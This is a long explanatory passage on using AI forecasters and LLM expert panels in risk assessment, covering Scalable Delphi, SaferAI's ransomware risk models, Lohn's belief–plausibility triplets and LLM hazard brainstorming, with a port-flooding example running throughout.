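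An accurate conditional forecast can also fail to show what a decision would change. Suppose the authority wants to know how a barrier would change a port's flood risk, so it asks how likely a flood is if the port builds one and how likely if it doesn't. Ports that build barriers tend to be the ones that flood, so an accurate forecaster could give the higher probability to the port with the barrier. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes the same problem in election forecasts. A party might nominate a left-wing candidate only during an economic crisis that already favours the party, which would make that candidate look stronger than a better one.

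He suggests asking an AI system for the causal answer, and FutureSearch added such a feature after reading his draft. This is probably the right question to ask, but nobody can score the answer, because the port will either build the barrier or not, and there will be no record of what would have happened under the other choice.

### Two test questions

In July 2026 Alexander tested the forecasting systems of FutureSearch and Preseen on two difficult questions. After some philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections, he asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster estimated 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording.

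The 7% had sensible reasons behind it, including more than 200 cold viruses, 50 years of failed vaccines and the likelihood that few people would use a nasal spray every day. Another reason was that the US doesn't routinely count colds, so even a real fall might be hard to verify. Some of the pessimism is therefore about measurement, which matters to a donor who wants to know whether the project will reduce colds.

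His other question was about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic verification of what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system put the probability at 1% and Preseen's put it at 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement is spending heavily to bring about such a treaty, rejected the figures. He thought the question was probably not of a kind that AI systems forecast well, and pointed out that AI experts had previously beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. He also admitted that it looked bad to reject the systems the first time their forecasts conflicted with his worldview.

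He is right about the range, but the colds question lies outside it too, because nobody has ever halved the rate of colds and we won't know the answer for 14 years. Unfamiliarity also makes an estimate more likely to be too high as well as too low, so it gives no reason to think the treaty's real chances are better than 2%.

His point about experts has some support in the 2022 tournament. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. For an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. But these questions were about how fast AI would improve, and a treaty also depends on whether two governments will sign it. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Expertise in AI may help in judging whether the verification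 technology could work, but it helps less in judging the diplomacy.

There is a reasonable case for trusting the systems anyway. Every political event is unique in some way, but people have still learned to forecast them. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes four tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded between 2011 and 2015 to find better ways of predicting political events. One question was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. Forecasters can approach a treaty the same way, for example by looking for comparable cases and noticing how many separate things have to go right.

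The human alternatives have no record at these probabilities either. According to the institute's post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people tend to treat tiny probabilities as zero, or exaggerate them when asked to consider them. A campaigner also has a stake in the answer. If Alexander rejects the 1%, he still needs another starting point, such as how often rival powers have agreed to inspect each other's most important technology.

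The short-term record does provide some protection against large errors. If a system gave 40% to events with a true chance of 2%, it would lose 0.144 points on each, and the error would soon show in its benchmark score. So the record gives some support to the claim that this treaty is unlikely, but hardly any to an estimate of 1% over one of 3%.

Alexander could also have accepted the number and kept his plans. The question required one particular method of enforcement, so a treaty that relied on human inspectors would have counted as a failure. A donor also needs to know how much the campaign raises the chance of success, and what success would be worth. The 1% and 2.2% figures don't measure the campaign's effect. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% could justify a great deal of spending if the treaty prevented a catastrophe.

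### Alternatives to a single probability

Perhaps an assessor shouldn't ask for a single probability when nobody can justify choosing 1% over 0.1%. Lohn (2026) makes this argument about AI catastrophes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He separates randomness, such as which face of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is printed on the faces. He argues that ignorance is the larger problem with new risks and that a single probability hides it.

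In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. One side is known to have a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, which he calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If the unseen sides have stars in the same proportion as the seen ones, the probability is 1/3.

Lohn writes such an assessment as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N). An analyst who considers an expert 30% reliable can multiply the expert's C and N by 0.3 and move the rest to I, which turns [0.2, 0.8, 0] into [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

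Separating the evidence for an event from the evidence against it can help show where people disagree. In a study Lohn cites, one group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and another at 0.1%. Both might hold the same Belief of 0.0005, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] respectively. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it. Lohn offers this only as a possibility, because nobody asked the participants for these numbers.

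The brief also explains how to combine experts' estimates. Suppose two experts give [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying their numbers gives 0.03 for agreement that the event will happen and 0.68 for agreement that it won't. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, and the rules for combining estimates differ in how they handle it. The table includes these rules and several other tools that Lohn mentions but doesn't work through. The fuel-terminal examples are invented.

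| Tool | What it does | Example | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and Plausibility | Separates supporting evidence from what remains possible | Star on the die: 1/6 and 4/6 | A single figure for expected loss, and a way to score the forecast |
| Dempster's rule | Combines independent experts and rescales to remove conflict | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | Any sign that the experts disagreed |
| Yager's rule | Combines independent experts and counts conflict as ignorance | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] | The difference between conflict and lack of knowledge |
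| Logarithmic pooling | Takes a kind of average when experts judged the same evidence | [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] give [0.052, 0.248, 0.7] | The extra support that independent evidence would add |
| Probability distribution | Gives a curve over possible rates | Explosion rate probably near 0.1%, with a 90% range of 0.01–1% | Honesty about the curve's shape, which the evidence rarely justifies |
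| Probability box | Puts upper and lower limits on such a curve | 50–90% sure that the rate is below 0.1% | Precision, as the limits widen through a long calculation |
| Interval or convex model | Bounds the possible values without weighting them | Rate between 0.01% and 1% | Any view on which values are more likely |
| Possibility theory | Grades how compatible each value is with what is known | A rate of 0.1% is fully possible, and 1% is possible to degree 0.3 | Numbers that can be multiplied by damage to get an expected loss |
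| Fuzzy set | Lets a category apply by degree | A $400 million loss is "severe" to degree 0.7 | Likelihood, because it describes vague words and not chances |

The rules leave the analyst a lot of freedom. If the analyst treats the two experts' remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance rather than certainty that nothing will happen, their combined Belief rises from about 0.03 to 0.32, and Plausibility reaches 1. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can produce strange and widely varying results, and that experts may be worse at estimating Belief than probability because they have had less practice at it. There is also no way to catch a bad estimate. For example, a forecaster who gives an event a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997 will look right whether or not the event happens.

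A hazard can also have high Plausibility because no one has looked into it. Lohn thinks alarmingly large Plausibility figures might prompt stronger policy action. They might, but an authority that ranked its hazards by Plausibility would put the least-studied ones at the top, whether or not they were dangerous.

### A decision still needs weights

The port authority has to move the fuel tanks or leave them where they are. Moving them costs $15 million a year, which is less than the expected loss from leaving them if the annual probability of an explosion is above 0.3%. Suppose an analyst reports [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The expected loss is then between $5 million and nearly $5 billion a year. If the authority judges by expected loss and leaves the tanks alone, it is acting as if the probability were below 0.3%, even if nobody states that number.

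Getting a single probability from the triplet requires deciding how to treat the 0.996 of ignorance. Lohn's formula leaves it out and gives 25%. Splitting it evenly between "explosion" and "no explosion" gives about 50%. If comparable terminals have a base rate of 0.1%, applying that rate to the unknown part gives about 0.2%, which is low enough to leave the tanks in place. The evidence about this terminal is the same in all three cases, so the estimates differ only because they treat ignorance differently. For a fuel terminal, using the base rate is by far the most sensible choice.

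Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, and also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Both questions are easy to put to an AI system, and the answers give an assessor specific claims to check. Sometimes a range is enough by itself. If the evidence supports a rate between 0.01% and 0.2%, moving the tanks costs more than the expected loss at every point in the range, so the authority doesn't need to know which point is right.

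## Can AI systems stand in for a panel of experts?

A panel of LLMs can come close to human experts' estimates for a few dollars, at least for probabilities near a known starting value. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, LLM panels' estimates have ranged from about a third to almost six times the experts' figure, depending on the model. Estimates within an LLM panel also vary less than those within an expert panel, which can make a doubtful estimate look certain.

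Most of the evidence comes from two projects. SaferAI compared an LLM panel with human experts on one of its models of AI-assisted cybercrime, and Lorenz and Fritz tested a fuller version of the idea, which they call Scalable Delphi. The projects aren't independent, because Lorenz and Fritz reuse SaferAI's expert data and Fritz co-authored SaferAI's paper.

### Nine experts and five personas

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts and an LLM answered the same questions about one of them, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each question described a task from a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks for AI systems). The experts and the LLM then estimated the value a risk factor would take if criminals had an AI system that could do that task and easier ones, but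 few harder ones.

Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability. Each estimate needed a range and a written reason, and the experts revised their numbers after a workshop. SaferAI had to approach 43 specialists to find nine who would take part. According to its post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, estimating one scenario this way costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

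The LLM panel was a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering under five personas. A persona is a description of an invented expert whose point of view the model is asked to take. One example in Murray and colleagues' methodology paper is a security tester who has worked for large companies and cares about what succeeds in practice. The model answered in a single round because a second round had not significantly changed the quality of its estimates in early trials.

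The LLM panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. When the team ran both sets of estimates through the risk model, the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large with the experts' estimates as with the LLM panel's.

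The totals differ so much because the risk model multiplies its factors. If the LLM panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success are each half of the experts' estimates, its total will be one-eighth of theirs, even if the two panels agree on every probability.

A few very high answers also raise the experts' average above the 75th percentile of their distribution, so comparing medians would probably show a smaller gap.

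Malcolm Murray, the paper's lead author, and his colleagues think the LLM panel may systematically underestimate total risk, but they also warn that all the experts' estimates might be far from the true value. Some experts made obvious slips. One put a factor at a third of its starting value, apparently having overlooked that value, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of AI capability.

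The LLM panel's lower figures may even be justified. One of the two benchmarks consists of puzzles from hacking contests, and the LLM's written reasons contained more doubt than the experts' about whether an AI system that solved every puzzle would be much help in a real attack.

Incident records could in principle settle the matter, but SaferAI has not yet compared its models with any. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that checking a model against past losses is difficult because sources vary widely in the damage they report.

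SaferAI used only the LLM panel for the other eight scenarios, and one cybersecurity expert looked through the results for implausible values. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### When better AI seemed to lower the risk

The LLM panel sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, which is inconsistent because the exercise specified that the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could. The experts' totals rose steadily with capability, but the experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give rising answers. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the study, they let each persona refer back to its earlier answers, and every persona's estimates of ransom payments rose from each capability level to the next. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from asking an LLM each question separately.

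In two of the other scenarios, the total risk with 2025-level AI was lower than the risk with no AI. The LLM's explanation was that unreliable AI tools would hinder the attackers. Another cause, according to Murray and colleagues, was that the LLM tended to replace the starting values with narrow, symmetrical ranges. Those starting values often had long upper tails, meaning that a few attacks do far more damage than most.

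This can lower the mean even when the most likely value goes up. For quantities, the team calculates the mean as (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest possible. Suppose the damage per attack without AI is between $100,000 and $3 million and most likely $200,000. The mean is $650,000. If the LLM then estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $300,000, with a range of $200,000 to $500,000, the mean falls by roughly half, to about $317,000.

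An assessor who looked only at the best guesses would miss this. The same could happen with port closures, where most of the expected loss may come from a rare closure that lasts months.

### How Scalable Delphi works

Lorenz and Fritz use LLMs for every role in a Delphi study. Five personas replace the experts, and another LLM, the mediator, summarises their answers between rounds. The program then combines the final estimates, usually by taking the mean or median.

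Everything an LLM panel sees is text in a prompt, so an analyst can change one paragraph and rerun the study. Repeating the SaferAI ransomware study took about 11 minutes and cost about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. An LLM panel can also answer the same question again with no memory of its first answer, which a human panel can't do.

### Predicting a hidden score

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on known values, because nobody can observe the true value of a latent quantity. They used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published scores for between 10 and 23 AI agents (LLMs set up to carry out tasks with software tools). They hid one score at a time, showed the panel the other scores and descriptions of the agents, and asked for the hidden score.

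The estimates followed the true scores closely. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 means the estimates and scores lie on a straight line. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the mean of the visible scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

The panel's estimates do not seem to come from memorized answers. Two of the benchmarks appeared after both models' training data ended. On the third, when the researchers asked for the scores without showing any other scores, the errors were about three to four times as large.

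This is still a much easier task than estimating a risk. The panel saw known values of the same quantity for similar systems, and it knew a good deal about how those systems compare. The port authority would be in a similar position if it knew the true closure rates at 19 comparable ports and had to estimate only the 20th, but then it would hardly need a panel. Many of the unknowns in SaferAI's risk models have no such set of known values.

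The correlations on one of the benchmarks, BountyBench, also somewhat overstate how well the panel predicts scores. BountyBench has three types of task, and agents score between 0% and 12.5% on one type but between 25% and 90% on another, so anyone who knows which type a hidden score belongs to can already make a fair guess. The correlation was at least 0.95 across all three types, but averaged 0.71 within a single type.

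On another benchmark, the panel made its largest errors when it had to extrapolate because the hidden agent was better than every agent in the list. Risk assessors often have to extrapolate too, for example when they estimate the effect of AI systems that don't exist yet.

The ranges did worse than the point estimates. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as confidence intervals. Human experts' ranges are often too narrow as well, but the IDEA protocol adjusts them for each expert's stated confidence. An analyst who entered the LLM's ranges into a risk model as 90% intervals would make the final result look much more certain than it is.

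The hidden-score test used one round of answers with no mediator, so it shows nothing about whether the discussion improves them.

### Taking the evidence away

An estimator that ignores its evidence can still get good results if its habitual answers happen to fit the questions. To check for this, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the hidden-score test with some of the information removed. In one version, they gave the panel only numbers, without the names of the agents or the benchmark. In others, they included the agents' names, the benchmark's name, or both.

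| Benchmark | Correlation with numbers only | Correlation with full information |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench (within each type of task) | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 |

The correlations are negative because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, while hiding a low score raises it. A forecaster with no other information who stays near that average will therefore give the best agents the lowest estimates.

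Most of the improvement came from naming the agents, while describing the benchmark made little difference. The panel evidently relied on what its models had learned in training about which AI systems are more capable. That is legitimate, but such knowledge may not help with a subject that a model's training data barely covers, such as a small port with no published accident history.

The test rules out an estimator that gives the same plausible numbers whatever it is told, but it doesn't show that the panel gives each piece of evidence the right weight. If the port authority told an LLM that comparable ports had 6 long closures in 300 port-years, an estimate of 12% should fall. Dropping to 11% or to 3% would be in the right direction, but the two estimates would lead to different decisions about the second channel.

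### Repeating three expert studies

Lorenz and Fritz also gave their LLM panels the questions from three earlier studies and compared the answers with the experts'. In one of these, a SaferAI study from March 2025, two groups of experts estimated the chance that an attacker would succeed at one step with help from AI systems at five levels of capability. The LLM panels put the five levels in the same order as the experts, and GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first group's by only 5 percentage points on average.

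However, the two expert groups differed by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from the second group on average. Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from the first group, and its estimates were mostly higher than the group's. The study does not show which group was closer to the truth.

Agreement with a panel is useful evidence only if the panel is accurate. An LLM panel that perfectly reproduced the experts' dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey would have been just as wrong about AI progress.

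Another of the repeated studies estimated how much melting of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will raise sea levels. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published it in 2019, so the LLMs may have been trained on it, but their answers still differed from the experts'. For 2050, under a high-warming scenario, both LLM panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the experts' 120. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the experts', while Claude Opus 4.1's was 2.6 times GPT-5.1's and much closer to the experts'.

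A coastal planner can't treat the LLM panels' estimate of 65 millimetres as interchangeable with the experts' estimate, but can't dismiss it as wrong either, since 2050 has not happened yet. The gap between the two estimates shows that the LLM panels did not simply look up the published answer. The gap appears even at the nearest of the study's four dates, so distance in time can't fully explain it.

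The researchers then gave the GPT-5.1 panel observations from after 2018. Each ice sheet's observed contribution was within 0.2 millimetres of its earlier trend, with margins of error of 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres. The panel's medians fell by 11% to 28%. The estimate for 2300 under high warming dropped from 1,178 to 941 millimetres.

A downward revision makes sense if the experts had expected the melting to speed up. But a few years of data that barely departed from the trend lowered an estimate for almost three centuries later by 237 millimetres, and nobody knows whether that was too much. Lorenz and Fritz correctly present the change as a demonstration that a finished study can be updated, and they don't claim that its size was right.

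### The same questions, with a different model

The third study, SaferAI's ransomware exercise, used the same nine experts. The LLM panels' probabilities were again close to the experts', but the two groups' estimates of the numbers of attackers and attempts were far apart, as these medians for the most capable AI system show.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
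|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year (the two multiplied) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

SaferAI had found that its LLM panel gave lower quantities than the experts. The GPT-5.1 panel's were also slightly lower, but the Claude Opus 4.1 panel gave about 13 times as many attempts as the experts. So LLMs don't consistently underestimate such quantities, and an analyst can't correct their estimates by multiplying them all by the same constant. Even two models from the same company, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, erred in opposite directions relative to the same experts, though the two teams also used different prompts.

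Reading the explanations doesn't help much, because panels can give similar reasons and reach very different estimates. Lorenz and Fritz's two panels listed the same limits on the growth of cybercrime, including law enforcement and a saturated market, but GPT-5.1 then multiplied the number of attackers by about 2.7, and Claude Opus 4.1 by about 18.

The researchers classified 1,862 written rationales, from people and LLMs, by the kinds of reasoning they used. After they controlled for the panel and the question, the kinds of reasoning explained only 1.8% of the variation in the estimates. An LLM's reasons for an estimate can be sensible without determining how high the estimate is.

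### An ambiguous question about ransoms

One of the ransomware questions was about the average ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is $550,000. SaferAI wanted experts to start from $550,000, but the question referred to the average over all successful attacks, which suggests starting from 30% of that amount, or $165,000.

The human experts all answered the question SaferAI had meant to ask. In each LLM panel, four of the five personas started from $165,000, a figure consistent with a reasonable reading of the wording. At the lowest level of AI capability, both panels' first-round medians were about a third of the experts'. At the highest level, GPT-5.1's median was below a third of the experts', while Claude Opus 4.1's was about three-quarters. After Lorenz and Fritz specified that the figure should cover only victims who pay, all ten personas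 started within 6% of $550,000.

The feedback round made matters worse. The one Claude Opus 4.1 persona with the intended reading started at $575,000, then cut its estimate to $275,000 after the mediator's summary showed that the others were much lower. Its explanation was, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward." The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had factored in the chance of payment.

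Human panels also misread questions, including two of the 14 Great Barrier Reef questions. A facilitator noticed the ambiguity on the reef panel because participants discussed it. Lorenz and Fritz noticed the models' mistake because they had human answers to compare with, and then tracked it through the models' reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Claude Opus 4.1's written rationales never mentioned the $165,000. Without the human panel, an analyst would have seen two models agree on a ransom of about $180,000 at the lowest level of AI capability and had little reason to question it.

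### Five personas are not five experts

An expert panel is useful partly because its members know different things. An engineer may have seen a crane fail, while an insurer has seen the claims from fifty ports. Asking an LLM to adopt different personas can lead it to emphasise different considerations, but every persona draws on the same training.

Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the personas affected the estimates in the ransomware study. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After the mediator's feedback, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

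In the March 2025 study, replacing the five security specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas also changed little, moving the panel's estimates by 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points with Claude Opus 4.1. The choice of model is therefore likely to matter more than writing better personas.

The LLM panel's small spread is easy to mistake for certainty. Its close agreement may only mean that one model gave much the same answer five times, whereas agreement in a human panel can mean that people with separate experience reached the same conclusion. On Lorenz and Fritz's measure, the experts' spread fell from 0.73 to 0.55 after discussion, and the GPT-5.1 panel's fell from 0.10 to 0.08. The GPT-5.1 panel ended with about a seventh of the experts' spread, even though another LLM's estimate of the number of attackers was 6.5 times as high.

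SaferAI's results have the same pattern. Its LLM personas varied less than the experts, and their uncertainty didn't consistently increase with the capability of the AI system. The experts became less certain as they moved from existing AI systems to hypothetical ones, as one would hope. Lorenz and Fritz compare the narrow spread to findings about LLMs that simulate survey respondents, whose answers match real people's on average but vary too little.

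They recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from the disagreement between models. This is good advice, and running a second model costs very little. An analyst could also weight the models by their performance on test questions, as *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) does. But different models can make the same error, as both did on the ransom question, so a small difference between their estimates doesn't prove that either is accurate.

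### Filling in a Bayesian network

Some researchers use LLMs to supply the probabilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached to each link. These networks need a lot of numbers. If ten causes can each close a port, a complete table needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of causes.

A common shortcut, called a noisy-OR, needs only 11 probabilities. These are the probability that each cause would produce the effect by itself, plus a "leak" probability for causes that aren't in the model. The chance of the effect is then 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …, with one p for each cause that is present. Suppose a severe storm alone has a 30% chance of causing a long closure, a strike alone has a 20% chance, and the leak is 1%. In a year with both a storm and a strike, the probability of a long closure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.8, or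 about 45%.

*Evaluating LLM-assisted elicitation of conditional probabilities in causal networks* (Kandris, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a network about city greening and rainwater management. It compares human experts, LLMs alone and LLMs given a selected set of documents. The LLMs generally ranked risks plausibly, and their numbers obeyed the rules of probability and changed little between runs. But they disagreed with the experts on individual probabilities, and in some tests those errors spread through the network to later results. Kandris and colleagues conclude that LLMs can provide a starting set of numbers but need expert supervision.

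Repeatability is a weak test here because an estimator can be consistently wrong. SaferAI's LLM estimator passed a similar test when Murray and colleagues described the same AI systems by their scores on two different benchmarks and got answers within 3.6 percentage points of each other.

A network that leaves out something important would still be flawed even if its numbers were accurate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* criticises the common assumption that a model's parameters are independent. Five parameters form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten parameters form 45. At the port, a severe storm might also damage the road that repair crews need, making a long closure more likely than the separate probabilities imply.

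A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* went further and argued that SaferAI should ask experts directly for the annual damage. He thought that multiplying many narrow estimates misses how people react. For instance, a profitable attack will attract more criminals, and heavy losses will lead companies to improve their defences. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It would like to ask both kinds and compare the results, but has lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

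An analyst could use an LLM panel to make that comparison with little effort. If the panel's direct estimate of annual damage were $10 million and the network built from its narrow estimates gave $200 million, at least one figure would have to be badly wrong. The analyst could then use the experts' limited time to find out why the figures differ. Agreement would be less informative, because both figures would come from the same LLM.

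### Turning an LLM's answer into a prior

An LLM's estimate can also serve as a prior, the starting estimate that an analyst revises with data using Bayes' theorem. This is appealing where records are short, since the data will eventually correct a bad prior, though more slowly the more certain that prior is.

Suppose an LLM panel puts the port's annual closure probability at 12%, and the port has had one long closure in 40 years. The analyst could treat the 12% as equivalent to a record of 3 closures in 25 years. Adding the port's history gives 4 closures in 65 years, or about 6% a year.

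But suppose the five personas all answered between 11% and 13%, and the analyst took that agreement as the real uncertainty. A standard error of one percentage point around 12% is about what 1,000 port-years of records would give. Adding the port's own 40 years of records makes 121 closures in 1,040 port-years, so the estimate is still 11.6%. The port's records have almost no effect because the analyst has given five answers from one model the same weight as 1,000 port-years of records.

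## What do AI-written scenarios add to a list of risks?

AI-written scenarios can add hazards that an expert team has overlooked, usually along with many duplicates and a few absurd suggestions. In tests since 2023, LLMs have been much better at suggesting hazards than at judging how serious or likely they are. An assessor can therefore use an LLM to add to the list, but needs other evidence to rank the hazards.

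### A path to harm

A scenario describes a path from a first event to a loss. In a scenario for the port, a hurricane might fill the channel with silt while every nearby dredger is busy elsewhere, closing the port for three weeks. The scenario is useful even without a probability, because the authority can check whether it has a contract that guarantees a dredger. But it doesn't show how often such a closure happens. In their risk models, Murray and colleagues write out the sequence of events first and estimate the numbers afterwards.

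If the port authority asks an LLM for fifty ways the port could close for more than a week, it will probably get fifty, even if few of them are likely. Giving each one even a 1% chance per year would imply, if they were independent, about a 40% annual chance of a long closure, whereas comparable ports had one in 2% of years.

### Tests against experts

In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams used ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 to analyse six consumer products, including fire extinguishers, hammers and window blinds. The method was failure mode and effects analysis, in which an analyst lists the ways a product can fail and scores each one for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, typically from 1 to 10. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. Thirteen product-safety professionals rated the output in 24 assessments.

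Reviewers rated the completeness of ChatGPT's failure list as good or better in about 79% of assessments, but they rated the likelihood scores as only poor or fair in about 70%. They were often surprised by how many failures ChatGPT listed. However, its list for fire extinguishers left out the pressure vessel, which is critical enough to need regular outside inspection. One reviewer found the advice on hammers so generic that it could have applied equally to a steak. Other suggestions were outlandish, such as keeping fire extinguishers wherever people use whiteboard markers.

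ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old, and the reviewers gave general impressions of the output instead of checking it against a reference list. The researchers also tried ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Each produced some useful hazard suggestions that the others missed, which is a reason to use more than one model for brainstorming.

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could add to experts' existing list of possible failures in radiotherapy planning software. Physicists and software developers used four LLMs, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to collect 190 possible failures. They discarded 44 as irrelevant or not meaningful and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that earlier expert analyses had not listed.

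When the experts scored those 79, only three exceeded the threshold for high risk. All three involved unclear responsibility, such as staff skipping a quality check because they assume the software has already done it. The skipped check resembled one on an earlier list, but the team counted it as new because it had a different cause. Finding three more serious risks is worthwhile when the software plans cancer treatment. However, the study had no comparison group, and another meeting of experts without LLMs might also have found new failures.

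The LLMs' average risk priority number was 110, compared with the experts' 36. The two groups gave similar likelihood scores, so the difference came from their severity and detection scores. When duplicates had different scores, the team kept the highest, which exaggerated the gap somewhat.

Car safety engineers do a similar exercise, and *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned 3,000 of their hazard cases into a test. In every case, a car produced drive force when it shouldn't have. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, read about the driving situation and had to describe the accident and who was at risk. They then rated how common the situation was, how severe the harm would be, and how easily people could avoid it. A standard table converts those ratings into a safety level, which determines how strict the design requirements are.

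The models usually identified the right people at risk, but their accounts of how the accident would unfold scored only about 0.2 out of 1 against the engineers' versions. The marking may be harsh, because in one published example the engineers' version mentions a downhill road, but the situation as printed doesn't mention a slope. The models also did poorly at assigning safety levels, with a best score of 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights each level equally. For avoidability, a few simple rules did better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

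Asking the models to write out their reasoning first often made the ratings worse. The models then rated 41.0% of the cases that needed special safety requirements as needing none, up from 14.9%. Nair and colleagues' LLMs had overstated risk relative to experts, but these models understated it in those cases, so an assessor can't assume that LLMs always err on the side of caution.

These studies kept people involved or gave the models a narrow task. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) tested how well ChatGPT and Gemini carry out system safety analyses alone, and found weaknesses in both.

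### Scenarios about the distant future

Researchers have also added LLMs to Delphi panels that assess scenarios for the distant future. Mueller, Thoring and colleagues, in *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI*, started with a 2021 study in which 20 experts rated 23 scenarios about offices 10 to 15 years ahead. In 2023 they asked GPT-4 to rate the same scenarios in the role of each expert. Its average ratings correlated moderately with the experts' (0.64), but it gave a rating of "very unlikely" only once in 420 ratings, while the experts gave it 41 times. An LLM that so rarely rates a scenario "very unlikely" will not help much in shortening a list.

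GPT-4 then wrote 30 variations on ten of the scenarios, with instructions to make them more interesting and speculative. Two researchers rated the variations independently and agreed that two were very innovative. They also rated 70% of the variations as more likely than the experts had rated the originals. This is surprising, because the variations were meant to be more speculative, but the researchers may just have been more generous than the experts.

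*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives AI a larger role than earlier work did. It uses AI to simulate experts and produce scenarios for transitions such as reaching net-zero emissions.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction error. The added detail fits the description and makes the story feel more likely, but adding a condition can never raise its probability.

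Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more probable, even to professional forecasters. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The first group's typical estimate was 0.14%, and the second's was 0.47%. Both events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, but the invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the story more convincing. LLMs can supply reasons like this for any scenario an assessor asks about.

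Some people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so part of the Linda result may come from the wording. Asking for counts also reduces the error. In a question about heart attacks, the error rate fell from 65% to 25% when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. An assessor could ask in how many of 1,000 port-years a scenario would occur.

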